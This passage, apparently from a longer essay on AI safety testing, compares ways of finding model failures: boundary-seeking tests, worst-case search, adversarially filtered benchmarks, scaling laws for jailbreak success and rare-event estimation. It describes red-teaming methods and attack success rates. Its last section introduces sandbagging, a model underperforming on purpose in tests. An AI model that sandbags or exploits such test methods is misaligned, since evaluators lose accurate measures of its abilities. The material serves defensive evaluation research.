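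These pairs mark the intended refusal boundary, and a boundary-seeking test finds the model's actual one. If a model handles both prompts in a pair correctly every time, p is 1 for each and the pair gets a learnability score of zero. If the model's refusal boundary is in the wrong place, the prompts with p near one half may be plainly harmful or plainly harmless. A tester needs both the pairs and the prompts with p near one half to measure the distance between the intended and actual boundaries.

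Many deployed systems have a separate filter that scores how likely each response is to be unsafe, t, and blocks those above a cut-off. If developers train a model only to avoid being blocked, it may learn to produce responses just below the cut-off, where the filter makes many of its mistakes. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) instead adds |t − 0.5| to the model's usual reward for helpfulness. This term is zero at the cut-off of 0.5 and highest when the filter is certain, so it rewards the model for avoiding the borderline responses that boundary-seeking tests are designed to find.

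They argue that at the best possible cut-off, showing and blocking a response are equally good, because otherwise the developer should move the cut-off. As the score moves away from that point in either direction, the better choice is at least as good as at the cut-off, so the system does worst at the cut-off itself. This holds only if a higher score means a greater chance of harm.

They tested four models together with the filter, using another model to judge what the user would see.

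| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Harmfulness fell in every case. The changes in helpfulness for the two larger Qwen models may be due to chance. On prompts designed to get around safeguards, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%.

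The reward for a clearly harmful response is no lower than for a clearly safe one, on the assumption that the filter will block the harmful one. One variation rewarded responses to harmful prompts for being more obviously harmful, and harmfulness rose in three of the four models because the filter didn't catch everything. Ball and Haupt also warn that their method could increase harms that the filter confidently misclassifies. A tester who looked only at responses with scores near the cut-off would miss those.

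### The capability-gap curve

Attack success also depends on how capable the attacker is compared with the target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, tested more than 500 pairings of attacker and target models. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and defined the gap as

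δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(s) = ln(s/(1−s)).

An attacker that scores 62% against a target that scores 85% has a gap of −1.24. For each target, the team fitted a straight line to the logit of the attack success rate, which gives

attack success rate = σ(c + kδ).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with the attacker as the candidate and the target as the item. The attack success rate is 50% at the curve's midpoint, δ = −c/k.

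But a success rate of 50% here doesn't mean p = 0.5. Panfilov and colleagues used 50 harmful requests, allowed up to 25 attempts at each, and counted a request as broken if any attempt worked. They took the better result from two attack methods. If all the requests were equally hard and the attempts were independent, breaking half of them in 25 attempts would take a success rate of only 2.7% per attempt, so p would be 0.973. The same 50% could also come from a target that always complies with half the requests and never with the others.

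The midpoint still measures how capable an attacker must be, relative to a given target, to break half of a fixed set of requests in a fixed number of attempts, so testers can use it to compare safeguards. The curve for the Llama 3 models lies further to the right than those for several other families, which means an attacker needs a larger capability advantage to succeed as often against Llama 3. Panfilov and colleagues also use the curves to predict that human red teamers will succeed less often as models become more capable.

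That prediction depends on how attackers prepare. The attackers in these pairings received instructions and feedback but weren't trained to attack through reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker with only 4 billion parameters, and within ten attempts it succeeded on 45% of test cases against a much stronger commercial model. They tested prompt injection, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but an attacker with a low score on a general benchmark isn't necessarily harmless. General capability is also an imperfect measure of defence. Three early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, and the team left them out of the general trend.

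The midpoint does not show which requests the target fails on or how much harm those failures do. It is also a poor guide to the end of the curve that matters most for safety. Even when the gap was below −3.5, Panfilov and colleagues put the limit on attack success at 20%, or ten of the 50 requests.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Very few researchers have rewarded an attacker for reaching an intermediate success rate. The clearest exception is Wang and colleagues' search for harmful requests that a model refuses about half the time. GPT-Red and the other training methods described above all reward attackers mainly for success, sometimes with a bonus for variety. Nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical attackers with the two rewards and compared what they find.

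A fair comparison would start with copies of the same attacker and a frozen target. One copy would get a reward of 1−p and another p(1−p), each estimated from eight runs per prompt, with the same bonus for variety and the same check that requests are really harmful. A third copy would get the ordinary reward for success from a single run per prompt, so it could try eight times as many prompts. Including it would show how much the attacker loses by trying fewer prompts, which is the main practical drawback of looking for attacks that succeed about half the time.

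The researchers would then run the collected prompts again to get unbiased estimates of p, and have people judge how serious each failure is. They should also train a copy of the target on each collection, then test each copy on new attacks from an unrelated attacker and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Reliably telling a 25% attack success rate from a 30% one would take about 1,250 new attacks per copy. The researchers would need to repeat the whole experiment several times, because attacker training results vary a lot between runs.

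The p(1−p) reward would be worth using if its prompts made the target more robust without causing more false refusals. If people judged most of those prompts to be ambiguous, the attacker would have found unclear requests instead of weak safeguards. Repeating the experiment with a defender that learns at the same time would show whether the choice of reward still matters when the difficulty keeps changing.

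## What boundary-seeking and worst-case search each miss

Until someone runs that experiment, a worked example is the clearest way to compare the two searches. Suppose a model will receive a million inputs, each of them routine, hard or hidden. It almost always succeeds on the routine ones and fails half the time on the hard ones. The hidden ones look routine, but the model always fails on them. The last column gives the harm, assuming that a failure on a hidden input does 1,000 units of harm and any other failure does one.

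| Kind | Inputs | Chance of failure | Expected failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 970,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 97 |
| Hard | 29,000 | 1 in 2 | 14,500 | 14,500 |
| Hidden | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The overall failure rate is 1.56%. Hard inputs cause 93% of the failures but only 1.4% of the harm. Each failure on a hidden input does far more harm, so fixing 15 hidden inputs prevents more harm than fixing all 29,000 hard ones. If all failures were equally harmful, a developer should start with the hard inputs instead.

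### What a thousand runs would report

Suppose the tester can do 1,000 runs and has a prediction of how difficult each input is. The predictions are right for the routine and hard inputs, but the hidden ones are wrongly predicted to be routine.

Random testing would draw about 970 routine inputs, 29 hard ones and one hidden one. The tester would see about 16 failures and report a failure rate of 1.6%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. That is a good estimate of how often the model fails, but the sample is a poor guide to harm because there is a 37% chance that it contains no hidden inputs. In that case, the estimated harm per input would be about 0.015 units, when the true figure is 1.01. With two hidden inputs, the estimate would be about twice the true figure.

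A boundary-seeking test would use all 1,000 runs on hard inputs and produce about 500 failures, so the tester would correctly estimate that the model fails on this group half the time. If the tester used the predictions for all other inputs, the estimated overall failure rate would be 1.46%, a tenth of a percentage point too low. But the test would miss every hidden input, and the estimated harm would be too low by a factor of about 70.

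The result of a worst-case search depends on how it finds its inputs. If the tester knew every success probability, the search would pick the hidden inputs and report a 100% failure rate. If it relied on the same predictions as boundary-seeking, it would pick the same hard inputs. A more realistic search might try 700 random inputs, then use the other 300 runs to retry the failures and explore similar inputs. It would have an even chance of hitting a hidden input, which would then fail on every retry. Otherwise, the tester would be left with about ten hard inputs. After ten retries of each, the worst would probably have failed seven or eight times by chance, so the tester would also overestimate its failure rate.

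### Failures on inputs that look easy

Better predictions wouldn't help a boundary-seeking test find the hidden inputs. Their learnability score is about 0.0001 while the tester believes they are routine, and it falls to zero once the tester learns that the model always fails on them. Multiplying the score by the harm doesn't help either, because the product is still zero.

One remedy is to reserve some runs for inputs that look routine, but this takes many runs. Reserving 100 of the 1,000 runs gives the tester about a 10% chance of including a hidden input. A 95% chance would take about 2,900 such runs.

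Unusual triggers make the problem worse. Suppose all the hidden inputs contain a date in a rare format, and the model fails whenever it meets one. The success probability then drops from 0.9999 to 0 as soon as the date appears, with no half-success inputs along the way to lead the tester there. (Bisection misses a second failing interval for much the same reason.)

The best current models still fail on questions that look easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four variants right on each of four attempts. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of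 the time would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of families, so the errors must be concentrated in certain prompts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

All five models reached 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so few of these prompts can have a success probability of zero. A boundary-seeking test that ran the prompts repeatedly would select many of them, but one that relied on human judgments of difficulty would skip them.

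These scores don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues selected for them. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers found such a failure absurd. The first condition is fairly lenient, because a prompt that all five models get right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of meeting it.

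### What the worst input leaves out

If a worst-case search finds a hidden input, the tester learns that the model can fail every time on an input that looks routine, but not whether the million inputs include ten like it or 100,000. The hard inputs cause most of the failures, but once the search has found something worse, nothing directs it back to them, so the tester doesn't learn where the model stops being reliable.

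Worst-case search also picks up mistakes in the test itself. Suppose one answer key in 1,000 is wrong, so the model gets no credit for a correct answer. This raises the reported failure rate in a random test by only about 0.1 percentage points, and it affects about one hard input in 1,000 in a boundary-seeking test. But it doubles the number of inputs that the model appears to fail every time, from 1,000 to about 2,000. Half of the inputs found by a perfect worst-case search would be errors in the answer key. Minimax curricula had a similar problem when they filled up with mazes that had no path to the goal.

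An input can also be valid but unrealistic. A search that can write any text may find a string of symbols that makes the model fail but that no ordinary user would send. This failure matters if the developer expects attackers, but much less if the developer wants to know how the model will behave for ordinary customers.

### Finding rare failures in simulated agents

Worst-case search is most useful when failures are too rare for random testing to find. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing, where failure meant hitting a wall or falling over. After about 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran as many random episodes as the agent had trained on would still have about a 7% chance of seeing no falls.

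If the tester knew each starting condition's chance of failure, the quickest way to see a failure would be to keep running the one with the highest chance. In practice, the tester has to predict those chances, and a predictor can't learn much from an agent that almost never fails. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. The search then repeats three steps until the agent fails:

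1. Draw a batch of starting conditions from the same distribution as ordinary episodes.
2. Pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. Run the agent from there.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These are medians over five agents for each task. The saving in time was smaller, because the predictor also needed training. For the humanoid, the search was still 61 times faster than random testing. It took 76 minutes to find a fall, including 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours on average.

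A simpler search replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent. It found none in one agent because that agent had learned to handle all of those conditions, though it still failed on others.

Every starting condition came from the ordinary distribution, so the failures were realistic, at least by the simulator's standards. The method's main weakness is that it assumes the finished agent fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't enough when this is false. In the million-input example, it would find the hidden inputs only if earlier versions of the model had also failed on them or similar ones. ProEval, which predicts a language model's failures from other models' results, makes a similar assumption.

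### Test sets made of failures

Designers of language benchmarks have built whole test sets with adversarial filtering, a kind of worst-case search in which they collect candidate questions and keep only those a chosen model gets wrong. The method became popular around 2020, when models were getting nearly everything right on existing tests.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that improvements are hard to measure when models already score near 100%. Reliably detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. But they argued that collecting failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, partly because it rewards models for being different from the ones whose failures were collected, rather than better.

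Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 questions right and have only ten failures in common. Model C gets 950 right, and A also fails the 50 that C fails. If the tester keeps only the 100 questions that A fails, A scores 0%, B scores 90% and C scores 50%. C is the best of the three but ranks well below B. The filter also removes questions on skills that A has mastered, so a new model could lack those skills without the tester noticing.

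Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the method with 18 language models on four datasets, using each model in turn as the filter. They trained many small classifiers on the filter model's internal representations, removed the questions that enough of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process. Then they ran all 18 models on the remaining questions.

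On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After the questions were filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The scores were so close together that a few questions could change the order, and the ranking depended heavily on which model was the filter. Models did especially badly on questions filtered with their own base model. All but the weakest fell several places in the ranking, and none rose.

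The filters also tended to keep questions with disputed answers. Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and they disagreed more often about the questions that stronger filters kept. Phang and colleagues couldn't say whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that combining several filter models might make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because every filter they tried tended to keep disputed questions. The rankings held up better on two datasets of commonsense questions that were harder for the models to begin with, and stronger models still tended to score higher on them.

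### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of filter to build *Humanity's Last Exam*, one of the best-known tests of expert knowledge. They collected questions from academic experts and kept those that leading models got wrong. Scale AI, one of the organisers, describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

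A filter that keeps only the questions models fail doesn't separate hard questions from those with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and models fail 20% of the sound ones. The filter keeps all the faulty questions but only a fifth of the sound ones, so 21% of the accepted questions are faulty. If the models improve until they fail only 5% of the sound questions, just over half of the accepted ones are faulty. People therefore have to check the accepted questions more carefully as models improve.

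The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that human reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers. The organisers put the figure at 18% after their own check.

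A team at Alibaba later reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the explanation, which doesn't count towards the score. The last two columns cover only text questions where the team changed the question or the answer.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
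|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, which implies that the changed questions make up about a quarter of the exam. These gains may be somewhat too large, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find and repair faulty questions. Human experts made the final decisions, but the process could still have favoured corrections that matched the models' answers.

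Correcting the faulty questions did not change the order of the models, but the errors had made every model look less knowledgeable than it was. This is a serious fault in a test meant to show how far models are from human experts.

Scores have still risen quickly. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the best model at launch scored 8.3%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 48.4% by February 2026. Newer models have probably passed that. The article also says human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with an exam in which a quarter of the questions needed correcting. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

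### Combining the searches

Uesato and colleagues also estimated how often their agents fail, using the same kind of weighting as Bayesian Safety Validation. They worked out how far a tester should favour likely failures. Let u(x) be the chance that input x occurs in ordinary use, f(x) its chance of failure and q(x) the chance that the tester picks it. The noise in the estimate depends on the sum of u(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all inputs, which is smallest when

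q(x) ∝ u(x)√f(x).

In the million-input example, this rule would give about 311 of the 1,000 runs to the routine inputs, 657 to the hard ones and 32 to the hidden ones. The standard error of the failure rate would fall from 0.39 points to 0.09. Random testing would need about 21,000 runs to match that. Most of the runs would go to the hard inputs, which the model fails half the time, although the rule isn't designed to favor that failure rate. If the tester wanted to estimate harm instead, 97% of the runs would go to the hidden inputs.

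All this requires good predictions. If the predictor misclassifies the hidden inputs as routine, the 1,000 runs have only a 28% chance of including any, compared with 63% for random testing. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the weighted method and using the random estimate if random testing finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of runs needed. Splitting the 1,000 runs evenly between the two methods would raise the chance of including a hidden input from 28% to 49%.

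In their experiments, the weighted method needed 750 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

The method also helped choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 humanoid agents, which gave no way to rank those 36. The weighted method picked an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose.

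The combinations in Bayesian Safety Validation and ProEval mainly helped testers find more failures. Bowman and Dahl instead suggest keeping the two kinds of test separate, with an ordinary benchmark for frequent testing and occasional competitions to measure how hard it is to find valid failures for each model. The competitions avoid the unfairness of filtering with a single model because they search for each model's own weaknesses.

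Once at least one model has failed on a prompt, Kelly and colleagues run every model repeatedly on a family of close variants. Across the 18 models, the share of families solved was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower when every attempt had to succeed than when one success in four was enough. A worst-case search that stopped at the first failure would not have shown how much this gap varies between models.

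## What each kind of test can support in a safety claim

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. Developers usually cite several kinds of test in a safety case, and these can support quite different claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do a dangerous task | It fails despite strong efforts to bring out its ability | One genuine success |
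| It fails less often than a stated rate | Few or no failures in many independent runs on realistic inputs | More failures than the rate allows |
| It is safer than another model | It does better on the same test under the same conditions | It does worse |
| No input makes it fail | A mathematical proof, or a check of every input | One failure |

A half-success point is most useful for comparing models, because it places them on a common scale. It says much less about the failure rate. Suppose testers grade harmful requests by how well they are disguised, from 0 for a plain request to 10, and two models each refuse half of the requests at level 5. With each step down, the odds of failure fall by a factor of 7.4 for one model and 2.7 for the other. On plain requests, the first model then fails about once in 22,000 times and the second about once in 150. (The 99% time horizon is hard to estimate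 for the same reason.)

An input that the model fails half the time disproves the claim that no input makes it fail. Finding no such input doesn't prove the claim, since a rare trigger can take a model from near-certain success to certain failure without there being any inputs that it fails about half the time. Testers also can't check every input. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small, a very small language model by current standards, has about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs. There are as many possible inputs of that length.

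A half-success point is also weak evidence that a model can't do something. If a dangerous task is well beyond that point and the model completes it only 1% of the time, a user who can recognise a good result has an even chance of getting one within 69 attempts.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a model gets through a whole safety test without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far this null result should change a developer's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model fails at an unacceptable rate f, or it fails half as often, which is acceptable. If the n runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^n under the first hypothesis and (1 − f/2)^n under the second. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio:

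Λ = [(1 − f)/(1 − f/2)]^n

The developer multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. If f is 1%, seeing no failures gives Λ = 0.07, which lowers the chance that the model is unacceptable from 50% to 7%. If f is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%. At that rate, an unacceptable model would fail about 0.5 times on average in 520 runs, so seeing no failures would not be surprising.

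Solving for n gives the number of runs needed, which is roughly 2 ln(1/Λ)/f. Kaur's table shows how quickly it grows.

| What a null result should achieve | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% | f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unacceptable | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give an unacceptable model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
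| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. A developer who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the last row. Kaur takes 100,000 runs as the practical limit. With that many runs, a null result can't even halve the odds if f is below about 1 in 72,000.

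These numbers also depend on how far apart the two hypotheses are. If an acceptable model never failed, cutting the odds tenfold at f = 1% would take 230 runs instead of 458. Testing for rare failures would still take far too many runs to be practical.

A developer can avoid choosing hypotheses by reporting an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model has no failures in 520 runs, the 95% bound is the failure rate f at which that result would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − f)^520 = 0.05 gives f = 0.57%. (For n runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.) The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57%, which would still allow about 5,700 failures in a million requests. The developer can't claim a rate below 0.1%, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 runs 59% of the time.

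Kaur argues that benchmarks are not close to worthless, and that a clean result can even be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 runs and f = 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the two hypotheses then predict about 5 failures and 3, so a single failure also favours the acceptable hypothesis. Kaur's formulas imply that a clean result outweighs a failure that favours the unacceptable hypothesis only if f is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. For rarer failures, the single failure is much more informative, carrying 26 times as much evidence at f = 0.01%.

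All these figures assume independent runs, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. If each template has 25 prompts and the correlation between their results is 0.1, a test of 520 prompts gives about as much information as 153 independent ones. The figures also don't apply to deployment unless the test resembles it. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found that benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries come from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

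### Attacks that break every model

A skilled red team can get far more evidence from each attempt than a fixed benchmark can, provided its attack separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose there are 100 models of each kind. The table shows how many survive each of three attacks. Two are Kaur's examples, and the third is the limiting case where the attack works equally well on both kinds.

| Success against unsafe and safe models | Unsafe survivors | Safe survivors | Chance that a survivor is safe |
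|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 90% and 85% | 10 | 15 | 60% |
| 90% and 90% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

All three attacks have the same success rate against unsafe models. Surviving the 90%-and-10% attack cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. Getting the same reduction from a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts at f = 0.1%. Surviving the 90%-and-85% attack five times in a row cuts the odds less than eightfold, and surviving an attack that works equally well on both kinds of model leaves them unchanged. If that last attack succeeds, it still disproves the claim that no input makes the model fail, but it doesn't help a developer tell whether the model is unsafe.

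In item response theory, this is the difference between high discrimination and almost none. If safe and unsafe models are one unit apart on the ability scale, the 90%-and-10% attack has a discrimination of 4.4 and the 90%-and-85% attack 0.46. Fisher information also falls to zero when discrimination does, but it measures how well an item separates models of nearly equal ability. Kaur's ratio compares two hypotheses that may be far apart, so it can be high for an attack that an adaptive exam would skip. For example, an exam aiming for a 50% success rate would skip an attack that breaks 1% of unsafe models and 0.01% of safe ones, even though one success would raise the odds that a model is unsafe a hundredfold.

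To use this analysis, testers need to know how often the attack works on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Finding out how often the attack works on acceptable models is harder. Testers also have to count an expert's 100 prompts as one trial if each prompt was adapted to the last reply. An independent repeat means starting again with a different person or random seed.

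The choice of attack matters just as much when a developer claims that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which they don't if one model faced a single attempt per request and the other faced ten. Second, the tests must measure those quantities accurately, which they don't if the automated judge makes more mistakes on one model's style of answer.

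Sampling settings can matter too. Chouldechova and colleagues attacked a model with 100 malicious prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt changed little except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. A model can therefore look equally safe at two settings when each prompt is tried once, but not when each is tried twenty times.

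Even a fair comparison needs a large sample. Kaur estimates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance of detecting that fall is 23%. Running the same prompts on both models should make the fall easier to detect if the models tend to fail on the same prompts, which Kaur's calculation doesn't assume.

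Kaur acknowledges several limits of the analysis. The mathematics is elementary, and the upper bound comes from a 1983 medical statistics paper. The failure rates in the tables are assumptions, and the attack success rates of 90%, 85% and 10% are only illustrations. The eight benchmarks in the study measure different things, and one tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Most importantly, Kaur's sample sizes grow in proportion to 1/f, and Kaur leaves open whether an adaptive method, which learns from earlier results, could do better when failures are rare.

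### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be the top prediction of a one- to four-layer transformer on random inputs. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs per case and found values between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with about 65,000 runs.

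Some of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that produce the token and weighted the results as Bayesian Safety Validation does. Others fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated to the rare outcome. Both kinds beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because a search doesn't help when it can't find any failing inputs.

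Parulekar and Liu (2026) confirmed that concern in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They repeated the comparison and found that the search methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The earlier scoring had hidden this because it used the true answers, which nobody has in real use, to adjust each method's estimates. The main extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

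Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of more likely steps. It keeps the activations closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, raises the threshold and repeats. If half of the samples pass each threshold, 30 steps reach a probability of about one in a billion. Steps that each succeed about half the time can therefore reach a very rare failure, as long as the tester can measure how close each sample is to failing. The method also relies on an assumed distribution of activations. It was less biased than the extrapolation method, but its errors varied more from token to token, and a poor fit in the tail caused some severe underestimates. When underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, the extrapolation method scored better, but only because it tended to overestimate.

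*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested full-sized models on school mathematics problems, using templates with about 100,000 variants each. Failures clustered on particular values. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The method identifies which values appear in failed problems, tests those values more often and weights the results accordingly. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished between two models that both scored above 99.9%, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

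However, if a batch contains no failures, the method draws the next batch from the same distribution, so finding the first failure still takes about 1/f runs. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures. Their method therefore doesn't remove Kaur's limit for a model that passes every test.

Yang and colleagues got past this limit, at least in controlled cases. They fix the prompt and estimate the chance that random sampling produces a rare output. Their method retrains a copy of the model until the output becomes common, samples from the copy and weights each result by how likely the original model was to produce it. In one set of tests, they estimated the chance that GPT-2 Small would produce a particular token somewhere in a 50-token output, with true probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling needed about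 92 million outputs to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while the new method needed about 1,100, plus 38,400 for training. For single tokens with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the average reduction in computation was more than 800-fold, and it tended to be larger for rarer tokens.

The efficiency gain was smaller for more complicated events. For outputs that had to contain three given tokens in any order, the largest gain was 11-fold. For a common sequence, which occurs about once in 390 outputs, ordinary sampling was 59 times as efficient as the method.

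This test works before anyone has seen a failure because the training signal guides it. Here the signal was the probability of the target token, but "helps to plan an attack" has no such simple signal. If the signal misses one route to the failure, that route can stay hidden while the measured weights look stable. The tester also needs access to the model's weights.

Another method estimates how often rare failures happen without changing the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a batch of responses at intervals, copy the ones that a guide score suggests are heading for a failure, and drop some of the others. They adjust the weights so that the estimate is right on average however good or bad the guide is. On a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 outputs, the best guides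 roughly halved the number of samples needed. A poor guide made the method less efficient than ordinary sampling. With random grouping, 91% of runs found no failure and so gave an estimate of zero, which isn't much use even if the estimates are right on average.

Adaptive methods can beat the 1/f rule when testers can describe the failure in advance and have a signal to guide the search towards it. I know of no reason to expect the same for a failure that nobody has thought of.

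### Forecasting from the worst few queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to predict failures before any appear. The researchers measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which is 1 − p in a safety test. Testers can measure this probability even for a query that has never produced a failure, because they can read the probability the model assigns to a specific harmful output without waiting for the model to write it.

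The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Writing e for an elicitation probability, the method converts each one to a score ψ = −ln(−ln e) and fits a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the elicitation probability to expect for the worst query in a larger sample. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln e for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor. If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%, the forecast is about 0.56% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

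When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time.

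The forecast assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's replies. It also assumes that the ten worst test queries already follow the pattern of the extreme tail, and that this pattern continues well beyond them. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

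Hidden failures do not follow the pattern. In the earlier example of a million inputs, a random sample of 1,000 may contain none of the inputs that always fail. The ten worst queries in the sample would then each fail about half the time, and nothing about them would reveal the hidden failures.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, violates this assumption and is a particular problem for adaptive tests.

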